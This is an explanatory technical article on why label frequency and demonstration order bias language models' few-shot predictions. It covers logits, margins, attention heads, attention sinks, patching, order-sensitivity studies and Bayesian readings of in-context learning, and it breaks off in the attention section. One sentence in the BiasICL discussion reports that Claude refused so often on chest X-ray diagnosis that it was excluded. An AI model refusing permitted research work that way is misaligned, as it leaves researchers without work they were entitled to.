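# Why label frequency and demonstration order bias in-context predictions, and how far attention explains it

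## How does a language model label a new input from a few demonstrations?

Few-shot prompting gives a language model a task by including a few worked examples in its prompt, the text that the model continues. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which presented OpenAI's GPT-3, typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as fitted into the model's input, followed by an unfinished case for the model to complete. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, don't change, so the model can use the examples only during the calculation that produces the answer. Researchers call this in-context learning.

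The simplest use of in-context learning is classifying sentences. The prompt gives demonstrations, each an input with its label, and ends with a test input that has no label. Models often favour the label that appears most often in the demonstrations (majority label bias) or the one that appears last (recency bias), although the order and mix of the demonstrations should matter little. To explain either bias, we need to know how a label gets from the demonstrations into the model's answer.

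### Labels with and without meaning

Here is a small sentiment prompt with four demonstrations, in a format that Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, used with GPT-3:

```
Input: The plot drags badly. Sentiment: Negative
Input: A warm and clever film. Sentiment: Positive
Input: I left before the end. Sentiment: Negative
Input: The whole cast is superb. Sentiment: Positive
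Input: I would gladly watch it again. Sentiment:
```

The prompt breaks off where the fifth label should stand, and the model has to supply it. "Positive" is correct. Now the same sentences with labels that mean nothing, in the plainer layout of Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*:

```
The plot drags badly -> bar
A warm and clever film -> foo
I left before the end -> bar
The whole cast is superb -> foo
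I would gladly watch it again ->
```

The correct answer is now "foo" solely because of the demonstrations. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A label position is the position of a demonstration's label token. The answer position is the position of the prompt's last token, here the final arrow, from which the model predicts the label.

Researchers use "foo" and "bar" as labels so that the model can't rely on the meaning of the label words. With natural labels, a model can get the last line right by recognising a film review and using what "Positive" meant in its training data, without using the pairing of reviews and labels in the demonstrations. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, call this task recognition, and contrast it with task learning, where the model has to learn the pairing from the prompt.

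Models differ widely in how far they rely on each source. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) compared ordinary labels, flipped labels ("Negative" after every good review) and unrelated labels such as "foo" and "bar". When every demonstration carried the flipped label, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, scored against the true labels, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, which means the model mostly followed the demonstrations rather than the meaning of the words. The accuracy of the original GPT-3 models fell no lower than chance. Unrelated labels also reduced accuracy much more in small models than in large ones. Results obtained with ordinary labels therefore reflect both sources, in proportions that differ from model to model.

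Arbitrary labels separate the two, and fairly small models can handle them. With two demonstrations per label, Llama-7B labelled between 69% and 100% of test inputs correctly across the five datasets that Yu and Ananiadou used. But practical prompts nearly always use meaningful labels, so a mechanism found with "foo" and "bar" needs a separate check before anyone applies it to "Positive" and "Negative".

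### From scores to a margin

A language model's output is a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.72) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so that all the probabilities are positive and add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. For classification, Zhao and colleagues read off the probability of each label word and take the larger one as the prediction. Suppose the model in the second prompt gives "foo" a probability of 0.60 and "bar" 0.08, with the other 0.32 scattered over the rest of the vocabulary. The prediction is "foo".

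The margin measures how strongly the model prefers the correct label, "foo". It is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Here the margin is ln 0.60 − ln 0.08, or about 2 nats, so the model finds the correct label about 7.5 times as probable as the wrong one. A margin of zero is a tie, and a negative margin means a wrong answer. When each label is a single token, both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels, so the margin is the difference between the two logits. Any part of the model that adds 0.5 to the logit of "foo" without changing that of "bar" therefore adds exactly 0.5 nats to the margin.

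Accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin. If a change to the prompt reduces the margin from 3 nats to 1, accuracy doesn't change, even though the favored label has gone from about twenty times as likely as the alternative to less than three times as likely. Studies of mechanisms therefore tend to report the margin or a similar measure, either alongside accuracy or instead of it.

### The residual stream and the layers

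These models are transformers, the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues presented in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and processes these vectors in a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the vector at each position as a residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the answer position by the unembedding matrix to get the logits.

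Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. The MLP multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It can transform the information already at a position and raise or lower a label's logit, but it cannot bring in information from elsewhere in the prompt.

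Only attention moves information between positions, so it is the obvious place to look for an explanation of what demonstrations do. The word "foo" on the second line can influence the arrow on the fifth only through one or more attention heads. This doesn't mean that attention decides the answer, since the MLPs also process the information that the heads move.

Each component adds its output to the stream, so the final logit is a sum, and one can calculate the direct contribution of each head and MLP. A normalisation step rescales the vectors, so the calculation has to hold that scale fixed. Gao and Gao calculated these contributions for every head and MLP on their prompts, and the total was within 0.05 nats of the model's actual logit.

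### One attention head, step by step

Llama-7B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, or 1,024 heads in total. All the heads follow the same procedure, but each has its own matrices, learned in training. We can look at a single head at the answer position.

The head multiplies the residual stream at the answer position by one matrix to get a query vector. It multiplies the residual stream at every position by two further matrices, which gives each position a key vector and a value vector. (Many papers also call the test input "the query". The query vector is something else.) The dot product of the query vector with a key vector, meaning the sum of the products of their matching entries, measures how well the two match. Divided by the square root of the vectors' length, it is the attention logit. A softmax over positions then turns the attention logits into attention weights, which add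 up to one. Finally the head takes the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight, passes it through an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. In symbols:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}} \qquad o_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

Here $i$ is the position that reads and $j$ is a position it reads from. The vectors $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the query, key and value, and $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key vector. The attention logit is $s$, the attention weight is $a$, the output matrix is $W_O$ and the head's output is $o$. The dot product is divided by $\sqrt{d}$ because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large values would push the softmax to extremes where training makes little progress.

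In a toy example, the head reads from only three positions: the first token of the prompt, one "bar" label and one "foo" label. The query vector is (2, 0, 2, 0), so $d = 4$ and $\sqrt{d} = 2$.

| Position | Key vector | Attention logit | e to that power | Attention weight | Value vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (0, 0) |
| "bar" label | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 2) |
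| "foo" label | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (2, 0) |

The weighted sum of the value vectors is (0.49, 0.18). Suppose the output matrix makes the head add the first number to the logit for "foo" and the second to the logit for "bar". The head then raises the margin of "foo" over "bar" by 0.49 − 0.18 = 0.31 nats. The query and key vectors determined how much weight each position got, and the value vectors and output matrix determined how that weight changed the logits. Real value vectors need not be this simple, and whether any head in a trained model copies labels this way has to be tested by experiment.

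### Masking and position

The sums in the formula run only over positions up to $i$ because the causal mask prevents each position from attending to later ones. Vaswani and colleagues implemented the mask by setting the forbidden attention logits to minus infinity, which gives those positions a weight of zero. In the example prompt, the answer position can attend to all four demonstrations. The first label position has only the first review before it, while the fourth has three complete demonstrations and the fourth review. Rearranging the demonstrations therefore changes the text each label position can attend to.

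The dot product does not itself depend on token position, so models need a way to represent order beyond the mask, called a position encoding. The original transformer added a position-dependent vector to each token's vector at the start. Most recent open-weight models use rotary encoding, which Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*, call a core component of modern transformers. It rotates each query and key vector by an angle that grows with the token's position. The rotation preserves the vectors' lengths, and position affects the match between a query and a key only through the distance between their tokens (*Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding*, 2026). Two labels with identical content can therefore get different attention weights because one is closer to the answer position.

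### The attention sink

In the toy case, two thirds of the attention went to the first token, which had nothing to contribute. Real models do much the same. Attention weights must add up to one even when nothing in the prompt matches a head's query, and trained models tend to put the surplus on a single position, usually the first. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) named such a position an attention sink. It found that in inputs of 4,096 tokens, the last token often put more than half of its attention on the first, in all but the bottom two layers. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 405B went to the first token on a typical prompt.

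The causal mask helps explain why the first token gets this role. Every later position can attend to it, but it can attend only to itself. According to *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025), this makes it a natural anchor for surplus attention. Barbero and colleagues argue that the arrangement is useful because it limits how much the positions blend into one another. When they changed one word of an input to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the effect spread much further through the model if the usual beginning-of-text token was missing. One head they examined in that model attends sharply to an apostrophe if one has just occurred and to the first token otherwise. The first token's value vector is so small that the head adds almost nothing when it attends there.

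Some attention sinks do carry content, though. When Gao and Gao replaced the value at the first position with the value from another prompt, the margin fell by 1.5 nats, so in their setting the value that the heads used by default carried content.

The sink also affects the size of a head's output. If the first token's attention logit in the table drops from 2 to 0 and nothing else changes, the weights become 0.21 for the first token, 0.21 for "bar" and 0.58 for "foo", and the head's contribution to the margin rises from 0.31 to 0.73 nats. Both labels' weights grow by the same factor, so "foo" still gets 2.72 times the weight of "bar".

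### Measuring what a component causes

A large attention weight shows where a head reads from, but the sink shows that this may have little to do with the answer. To find out what a component causes, researchers interfere with it. In ablation, they remove a component's output and measure the change in the prediction. Yu and Ananiadou set a head's parameters to zero, while Gao and Gao replace the head's output with its average over many prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, think using the average is slightly better justified, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt and saves its internal vectors, then runs it on a second prompt that differs in one respect, such as having "foo" and "bar" swapped throughout. During the second run, the experimenter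 replaces a chosen vector with the saved one. If the margin moves towards its value in the first run, that vector carried some of the difference between the two prompts.

Both methods can mislead. If two heads do the same job and either is enough, removing one changes nothing, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that it did nothing. Sometimes other heads compensate only after a head is damaged, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case where this restored about 70% of the lost effect. Putting a working vector into a run that otherwise fails tests whether the vector is sufficient, while corrupting a vector in a run that works tests whether it is necessary, and the two tests can give different results for the same head. A patching result also holds only for the contrast between the chosen prompts. A pair that differs in its labels can reveal where the model represents the labels, but it can't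 reveal any component that works identically in both prompts.

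## How much do label frequency and order change the answers, and when is that an error?

Majority label bias, recency bias and primacy bias (a shift towards the labels of the first demonstrations) each make a particular label more likely. Order sensitivity is broader and covers any change in predictions or accuracy from rearranging the same demonstrations, regardless of which label becomes more likely.

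Many experiments measure only accuracy, which has no direction. Suppose a test set has 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, and three orders of the same four demonstrations give these (invented) results:

| Order | Positive reviews labelled correctly | Negative reviews labelled correctly | Times the model answers "Positive" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 100 | 90% |
| B | 20 | 100 | 20 | 60% |
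| C | 100 | 20 | 180 | 60% |

Orders B and C have the same accuracy, although the model nearly always answers "Negative" with one and "Positive" with the other. A fall in accuracy from 90% to 60% needn't involve a shift towards either label, since a model that mislabelled 40 reviews of each kind would also score 60%. We have to count how often the model gives each label to find the direction of a shift. *Beyond Performance* (2024) therefore measures label bias separately from accuracy, as a tendency to give certain answers a higher probability regardless of the test input. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tracks how often a model that grades answers outputs "Yes" as the balance of its demonstrations changes.

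Frequency and recency are also easy to confuse. If we add a Negative demonstration at the end of a prompt, Negative becomes both more frequent and more recent. To test recency alone, we can keep the demonstrations fixed and change only their order. To test frequency alone, we can change the label counts and randomise the order.

### The early measurements

Zhao and colleagues ran their smallest GPT-3 model (2.7 billion parameters) on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. They picked ten sets of four demonstrations and tried every order of each set. Rearranging the same four demonstrations could move accuracy from 54.3%, barely above chance, to 93.4%.

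They also counted the model's predictions on a balanced set of test inputs to see which label it favoured. After two positive and then two negative demonstrations (P P N N), the model strongly favoured Negative. Prompts with more of one label generally pushed the model towards that label, but after P P P N, nearly 90% of its predictions were Negative, so the last label outweighed the first three.

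A single demonstration could lower accuracy in the same way. On DBPedia, a task with 14 topics, average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no demonstrations to 25.9% with one. Zhao and colleagues traced such drops to the model repeating the demonstration's label.

The effects also appeared outside classification. In a fact-retrieval test called LAMA, the model completes statements such as "Obama was born in". With four demonstrations, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the demonstration answers, when only 24.7% should have. Zhao and colleagues also calculated how much too often the model repeated the answer from each position in the prompt. The excess was larger for the last two demonstrations (14.3 and 16.1 percentage points) than for the first two (8.5 and 8.3).

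Much of the error came from a misplaced decision boundary. With one sentiment prompt, the model called too many reviews Positive, but its accuracy would have been 94% if the cut-off had been a Positive probability of 0.68 instead of 0.5. A probability of 0.68 corresponds to log-odds of ln(0.68/0.32), or about 0.75 nats. So the model could tell good reviews from bad ones quite well, but a roughly constant bias of 0.75 nats toward Positive lowered its accuracy.

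In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of demonstration order on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 0.1 billion to 175 billion parameters. They took four SST-2 demonstrations, two per label, and tried all 24 orders. Some orders gave more than 85% accuracy and others about 50%. Both labels were equally frequent in every prompt, so majority label bias can't explain the difference.

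Good orders also did not carry over from one model to another. One order scored 88.7% with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% with the 0.8-billion one. When Lu and colleagues ranked the 24 orders by accuracy, the rankings for the 2.7-billion and 175-billion GPT-3 models had a correlation of only 0.05. They also compared the six possible label patterns, such as N N P P and P N P N, and the best ones varied between models with no visible regularity.

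Recency bias alone doesn't easily explain this. If all these models had the same recency bias and nothing else mattered, N N P P and P P N N should do badly in every one of them. The evidence is weak, because six patterns are few for a rank correlation, but it suggests that the content of the demonstrations, or something particular to each model, matters too. Most of the failing prompts produced very lopsided predictions, so a bad order usually does push the model towards one label, but we can't tell from the order alone which prompts will do so.

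Increasing model size made accuracy more consistent on only some tasks. For the 175-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs was 0.6 percentage points on SST-2 but 7.3 on Subj, which involves classifying sentences as subjective or objective.

### Order sensitivity in newer models

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are old models, and their swings are a poor guide to current ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, compared the effect of order with the effect of choosing different demonstrations altogether. For each task they made ten sets of demonstrations, put each set in ten orders, and measured accuracy on 500 test inputs, which gives a ten-by-ten grid of accuracies. Order sensitivity is the standard deviation across the ten orders of one set, averaged over the sets. Selection sensitivity is the standard deviation across the ten sets with the order held fixed,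 averaged over the orders. (To hold an order fixed across different sets, they first sorted each set by label and alphabet, and then applied the same rearrangement to all of them.)

Here are some of the results from Li and colleagues, in percentage points of accuracy, averaged over classification and generation tasks:

| Model | Order sensitivity | Selection sensitivity | Selection ÷ order |
|---|---|---|---|
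| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.23 | 2.45 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.19 | 1.55 | 1.30 |
| DeepSeek Distill 1.5B | 3.62 | 3.64 | 1.01 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.57 | 2.62 | 1.67 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.34 | 1.98 | 0.85 |

Across all models, order sensitivity averaged 1.97 points and selection sensitivity 2.25, so the order of the demonstrations mattered nearly as much as which ones they were. In Li and colleagues' figures, several smaller models have higher order sensitivity than GPT-5 Nano, which they describe as the model most sensitive to order, so that description is true only relative to its selection sensitivity. If a model samples its answers at random, some of this variation would appear even with the order held fixed.

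The standard deviation of 2 points can't be compared directly with the swings in GPT-3, which are ranges. If accuracies follow a bell curve with that standard deviation, the best and worst of 24 orders will typically lie about 8 points apart, still far less than the 39 points Zhao and colleagues reported for their extreme case. For the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 on SST-2, Lu and colleagues reported a standard deviation of 10.7 points, several times larger than any in the table. Part of the decline may come from differences between the tasks rather than the models. And since Li and colleagues measured only accuracy, we can't tell from their figures whether the remaining sensitivity favours late labels, early labels or neither.

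Order matters even less in some newer work. In *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026), which covers text classification and linear regression, the standard deviation across orders was about 11% of the average loss, small enough that the analysis leaves order out. Gao and Gao found that permuting twelve demonstrations left the mean margin unchanged, though margins on individual prompts could still have changed a lot if the changes cancelled out.

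The number of demonstrations also matters, and its effect depends on the task. Lu and colleagues found that adding demonstrations did not reliably make GPT-2 less sensitive to order. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-14B with five random orders of each set. Classification accuracy varied little across orders with many demonstrations. In mathematical tasks whose demonstrations included worked solutions, the variation grew with the number of demonstrations for both models, although Qwen3 writes out its reasoning before it answers. A worked solution can prepare the reader for the next one, so it isn't obvious that order should be irrelevant in these tasks.

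There is less evidence about the strongest current models. Li and colleagues left out the full-size GPT-5 and the Claude models because of cost. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) studied the position of answer options and of relevant information in a text, not the order of demonstrations. It found that position affects larger models much less, and that performance becomes nearly uniform across positions when models reason at length before answering. These results make it plausible that the largest models are also less sensitive to demonstration order in classification, but the results of Chung and colleagues are a reason not to extend that guess to reasoning tasks.

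### Label frequency in newer models

The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) tested how strongly its models' predicted labels depended on the majority label among four SST-2 demonstrations. The association was weaker in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions.

Label frequency still affected commercial models in 2024. In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on medical images. One task was to say whether a skin lesion was malignant, the other whether a chest X-ray showed a collapsed lung. Each demonstration was an image with a diagnosis. They kept the number of demonstrations constant, raised the share with a positive diagnosis, and recorded how often the models gave a positive diagnosis on a fixed set of test images. That rate rose almost linearly with the share of positive demonstrations, apart from two outliers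 on the X-rays, both with prompts in which every demonstration was positive. Claude declined to answer so often on the X-rays that they excluded it from that part. Because they varied the label share directly and repeated each condition with different demonstrations and orders, this is fairly clean evidence of a frequency effect.

In a second experiment, they varied the share of positive diagnoses separately for two groups of patients. When malignancy was more common in the demonstrations showing dark skin than in those showing light skin, the models diagnosed it more often in test patients with dark skin, by up to about 30 percentage points. The largest gap between men and women in the X-ray task was closer to 10 points. The difference may be because the models could identify skin type accurately from a photograph but were much worse at telling sex from an X-ray. So the effect of label frequency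 can depend on which demonstrations the test input resembles, and isn't always one constant added to every prediction.

*Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and three Qwen3.5 models with much longer prompts. Each prompt contained between 128 and 1,024 demonstrations, which were reasoning steps labelled "correct" or "incorrect", and 66% to 95% of them were correct. The models then judged new steps. The paper scored them by balanced accuracy, which gives both labels equal weight by averaging the share of correct steps accepted and the share of incorrect steps rejected. The average over models and tasks was 59.86%, while a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

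On a task about tracking objects, Qwen3.5-27B was given 689 demonstrations, 77% of them correct steps. It accepted 98% of the correct steps but rejected only 42 of the 104 incorrect ones. Llama-3.1-8B accepted every step on this task. Majority label bias would produce this pattern, but the pattern isn't universal. On a word-sorting task where 82% of the demonstrations were correct steps, Qwen3.5-9B gave every new step the rarer label, incorrect.

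Mo and colleagues didn't run the same models with balanced demonstrations, so we can't say how much of the poor performance comes from label frequency and how much from the difficulty of the task. They also tested a second method on the same demonstrations. In this method, the language model only encodes each step as a vector, and a separate model, trained to predict from tables of data, judges whether the step is correct. With Qwen3.5-27B as the encoder, it rejected 93 of the 104 incorrect steps and accepted 96% of the correct ones. The skewed demonstrations therefore held enough information to distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones.

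### When is it right to favour the common label?

A model can be right to favor the more frequent label. If most emails in an inbox are spam, a good filter should need less evidence to call the next one spam. Whether this is an error depends on how strongly the model favors that label and whether the demonstrations are representative of the inputs that follow.

Bayes' rule, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, gives a benchmark. Take three positive demonstrations and one negative. Let θ be the share of Positive labels in the source the demonstrations come from. Someone who knows nothing about θ could start by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform or Beta(1,1) prior. After $k$ Positive labels in $n$ demonstrations, the expected share of Positive labels is

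$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

With three out of four, this gives 4/6, or about 67%, which is less than the observed 75% because four demonstrations are weak evidence. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula as the standard for judging how models predict coin flips.

The label counts then combine with the content of the test input $x$:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{Positive})}{P(\text{Negative})} = \ln\frac{P(x \mid \text{Positive})}{P(x \mid \text{Negative})} + \ln\frac{k+1}{n-k+1}$$

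The first term on the right measures how much better the test input fits a positive label than a negative one. The second term is the label prior from the counts. In the example it is ln(4/2), or about 0.69 nats, in favour of Positive. This raises the margin by 0.69 nats when Positive is the correct label and lowers it by the same amount when Negative is.

This shift changes the answer only in close cases. A review whose wording favours Negative by 3 to 2 becomes Positive by 4 to 3, while one that favours Negative by 4 to 1 remains Negative by 2 to 1. More demonstrations with the same proportions justify a larger shift, because they are better evidence about θ. Twelve positive labels out of sixteen justify a shift of 0.96 nats, and the shift approaches ln 3, or 1.10 nats, as the number of demonstrations grows.

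This assumes that the demonstrations and the test inputs come from the same source in the same way. If a developer instead picked three positive examples and one negative because she had those to hand, the counts carry no information about the next review and don't justify any shift. You often can't tell from the prompt how the examples were chosen, so the same response can be sensible or wrong depending on something the prompt doesn't show.

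Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-3 on balanced data, where favouring the majority label could only lower accuracy. A model that inferred from P P P N that two thirds of labels were Positive would have drawn a reasonable conclusion from misleading evidence. GPT-3 instead moved a long way towards Negative, even though the counts favour Positive by 0.69 nats. No assumption about how the experimenters chose the labels makes that a sensible use of the counts.

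In the object-tracking task of Mo and colleagues, 77% of the test steps were correct, almost exactly the same share as in the demonstrations, so a shift of about 1.2 nats towards "correct" was justified. Balanced accuracy ignores how common each label is, so it can penalise a model for making this shift. But Qwen3.5-27B's ordinary accuracy was also well below that of the second method, at 85% against 94%. It therefore made avoidable errors by either measure, whether because it shifted too far or because it attended too little to the content of the steps.

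For the medical images, Xu and colleagues recommend that developers match the share of each label in the prompt to the share they expect among patients, both overall and within each group. The model's tendency to follow label frequency then becomes useful. However, developers need to know those shares in advance, and if a hospital gets them wrong, the error will bias the model's diagnoses.

### Why order should not matter

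The formula depends only on the number of Positive labels and the number of demonstrations, so P P P N, P P N P and N P P P all give 4/6. This follows from an assumption called exchangeability, which means that every rearrangement of a sequence of observations has the same probability. Independent draws from a single source are always exchangeable.

We can check this in the example by multiplying the predicted probabilities of the labels. For P P P N, they are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 1/5. For N P P P, they are 1/2, 1/3, 2/4 and 3/5. Both products are 1/20, so the two sequences are equally likely even though the individual predictions differ. Both sequences also give the same prediction for the fifth label.

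A model can be right to lean towards the frequent label, but shuffling exchangeable demonstrations should not change its prediction. If the model gives the same review different probabilities after PPNN and NNPP, at least one of them is wrong.

Giving recent examples more weight makes sense when the source changes over time. For example, recent customer complaints may predict tomorrow's complaints better than last year's do. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested open-weight models on sequences in which the first 50 flips came from a coin that landed heads 75% of the time and the next 50 from a coin that landed heads 25% of the time. They compared the models' predictions with a version of Bayesian updating that multiplies the old counts by a factor γ before adding each new flip. All flips count equally when γ is 1, and older flips count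 less when it is lower. A value slightly below 1 described the models much better than 1 did, and in some cases fitted them almost perfectly.

A mild discount like that can't explain what GPT-3 did with P P P N, though. With the same rule and a uniform prior, the last Negative outweighs the three earlier Positives only if γ + γ² + γ³ is less than 1, which requires γ to be below about 0.54. Each demonstration would have to count for little more than half as much as the one after it. That could be reasonable for a source that changes very fast, but not for film reviews in a random order.

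### Is in-context learning a form of Bayesian inference?

Several researchers have proposed that models do something close to Bayesian inference when they learn from a prompt. If their inference were exactly Bayesian, majority label bias would be a justified response to the label counts, and exchangeable demonstrations would produce no recency bias.

Decent evidence suggests that models update in roughly the right direction. Gupta and colleagues found that the models they tested started out expecting too many heads, and that describing a coin's bias in words had little effect on the models without instruction training. Showing the models flips worked better, and as few as three brought their predictions noticeably closer to the true share of heads. The researchers conclude that the remaining errors came mostly from bad starting assumptions rather than bad updating. In a classification prompt,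 the equivalent would be a label prior that is wrong before the first demonstration.

Samanta and colleagues got less positive results when they tested the updating itself. They showed Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models up to 100 coin flips and compared each prediction with the Beta(1,1) formula. As the models saw more flips, their predictions for different coins moved apart, more clearly in larger models. But small models often stayed too close to 50%, and large ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%. Such an overshoot would make majority label bias too strong even where the label counts are a fair guide. But coin flips have no content to classify, so we can't assume that the same models overshoot by the same amount on film reviews.

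The main argument against the Bayesian reading comes from exchangeability. Bruno de Finetti proved, roughly, that a predictor treats an indefinitely long sequence as exchangeable exactly when it behaves as if it had a prior over some hidden quantity, such as θ, and updated it by Bayes' rule. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (2024) uses this link to interpret in-context learning as Bayesian inference. This interpretation holds only if exchangeability does.

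Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of exchangeability called the martingale property. Suppose a model has seen 50 coin flips and gives heads a probability of 60% on the next one. The model then generates 20 more flips and predicts the one after those, and this is repeated many times. The generated flips contain no new information about the coin, so the predictions should still average 60%. If the average drifts, the model's own output has systematically shifted its predictions.

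Falck and colleagues ran tests of this kind on Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With 50 observed flips and 25 generated ones, most models, though not GPT-4, stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor. With 100 generated flips, more of them fell outside it. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. They conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

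That conclusion holds for exact Bayesian inference but counts less against approximate inference. As Falck and colleagues point out, small errors build up over a long run of generated text, whereas few-shot classification needs only one prediction after the demonstrations. Shuffling the demonstrations is therefore a more direct test for few-shot classification. GPT-3 fails this test badly, with large swings, while newer models fail it mildly, with swings of a few points.

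Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not in Realization*, accept that order dependence rules out exact Bayesian inference and ask how much it costs. They measure cost by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Let $b$ be the Bayesian prediction, $q_g$ the model's prediction with order $g$, and $\bar{q}$ the average of the model's predictions over all orders. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra log loss one can expect from using the second distribution when the first is true. Then

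$$\text{average of } \mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, q_g) = \mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, \bar{q}) + J, \qquad J \ge 0$$

The first term on the right is the error that remains after averaging over orders. $J$ is the price of using a single order.

A model can be perfectly Bayesian on average over demonstration orders and still have a strong recency bias in every prompt. Suppose two demonstrations are positive (P), two are negative (N), and the test input is uninformative, so the right prediction is 50%. The model gives Positive 80% with the order N N P P and 20% with P P N N. The average is exactly right, so the first term is zero, but either order adds 0.22 nats of log loss per prediction, which is $J$.

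In practice, Chlon and colleagues mostly measured much smaller increases in log loss. After 256 random binary symbols, Qwen2.5-7B's log loss was 0.020 bits per symbol (about 0.014 nats) higher than that of the Bayesian predictions. With only four symbols, the model's predictions, averaged over orders, were closer to a Bayesian estimate than to the raw frequencies. In the example of three positives and one negative, the Bayesian estimate for a positive is about two thirds and the raw frequency is 75%. They also gave the model eight demonstrations in 16 orders on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Averaging the predictions over the orders reduced log loss by only 0.0023 nats. Of the 359 questions that the averaged predictions got wrong, the model got 319 wrong in every order.

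These are averages over many prompts, but a developer typically writes one prompt and uses it for every input. If that prompt has a bad order, the error recurs across inputs, as it did with the 54% prompt of Zhao and colleagues. Demonstrations also probably have less influence on MMLU than on a task with arbitrary labels, because each MMLU item is a different question and the answers depend heavily on what the model has already learned.

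Chlon and colleagues also looked for the source of the order dependence. In Qwen2.5-7B, they restarted the model's position numbering at each demonstration without changing the text or the weights. When the model was predicting random symbols, this reduced the variance across orders about 21-fold and raised log loss only slightly, from 0.616 to 0.636. On a task where the first demonstration was the relevant one, the same change raised log loss from 0.12 to 0.66, because the model needed the position information to find that demonstration.

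They then trained small transformers from scratch, found that order had no effect in models without a position encoding, and concluded that the encoding causes the problem. But these small models produce their answer by pooling over all positions, so by design they ignore order unless an encoding supplies it. In an ordinary language model, the causal mask also distinguishes early demonstrations from late ones, since a label can draw only on the text before it. The position numbers clearly matter a great deal in Qwen2.5-7B, but the results from the small transformers can't rule out the mask as a second cause.

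## How does attention carry labels from the demonstrations to the answer?

Most attention-based explanations of the two biases start from the same account of how a label gets from a demonstration into the answer, which we can call the label-transfer hypothesis. In the earlier prompt, "foo" follows praise and "bar" follows complaints. In the early and middle layers, attention heads at each label position copy content from the preceding review into the label's vector. The vector at a "bar" position then represents both the word "bar" and the fact that it follows a complaint. In later layers, heads at the answer position compare the test input with each label position. The test input is praise, so the "foo" positions match it better and get more attention weight. The heads copy label information from the positions they attend to, which raises the logit of "foo".

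If this is right, anything that gives one label's positions more attention weight will tend to push the answer towards that label, whether or not the test input supports it. Attention could produce both the label-frequency bias and the order bias in this way.

### Label words as anchors

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed an early version of the hypothesis in *Label Words are Anchors*. They gave GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) one demonstration per label on four classification tasks with ordinary labels. To test whether label positions collect the content of the demonstrations, they stopped those positions from attending to any earlier text in the first five layers. This changed the models' predictions a lot. Doing the same in the last five layers, or at randomly chosen non-label words, made little difference. So label positions take in information in the early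 layers that the predictions depend on.

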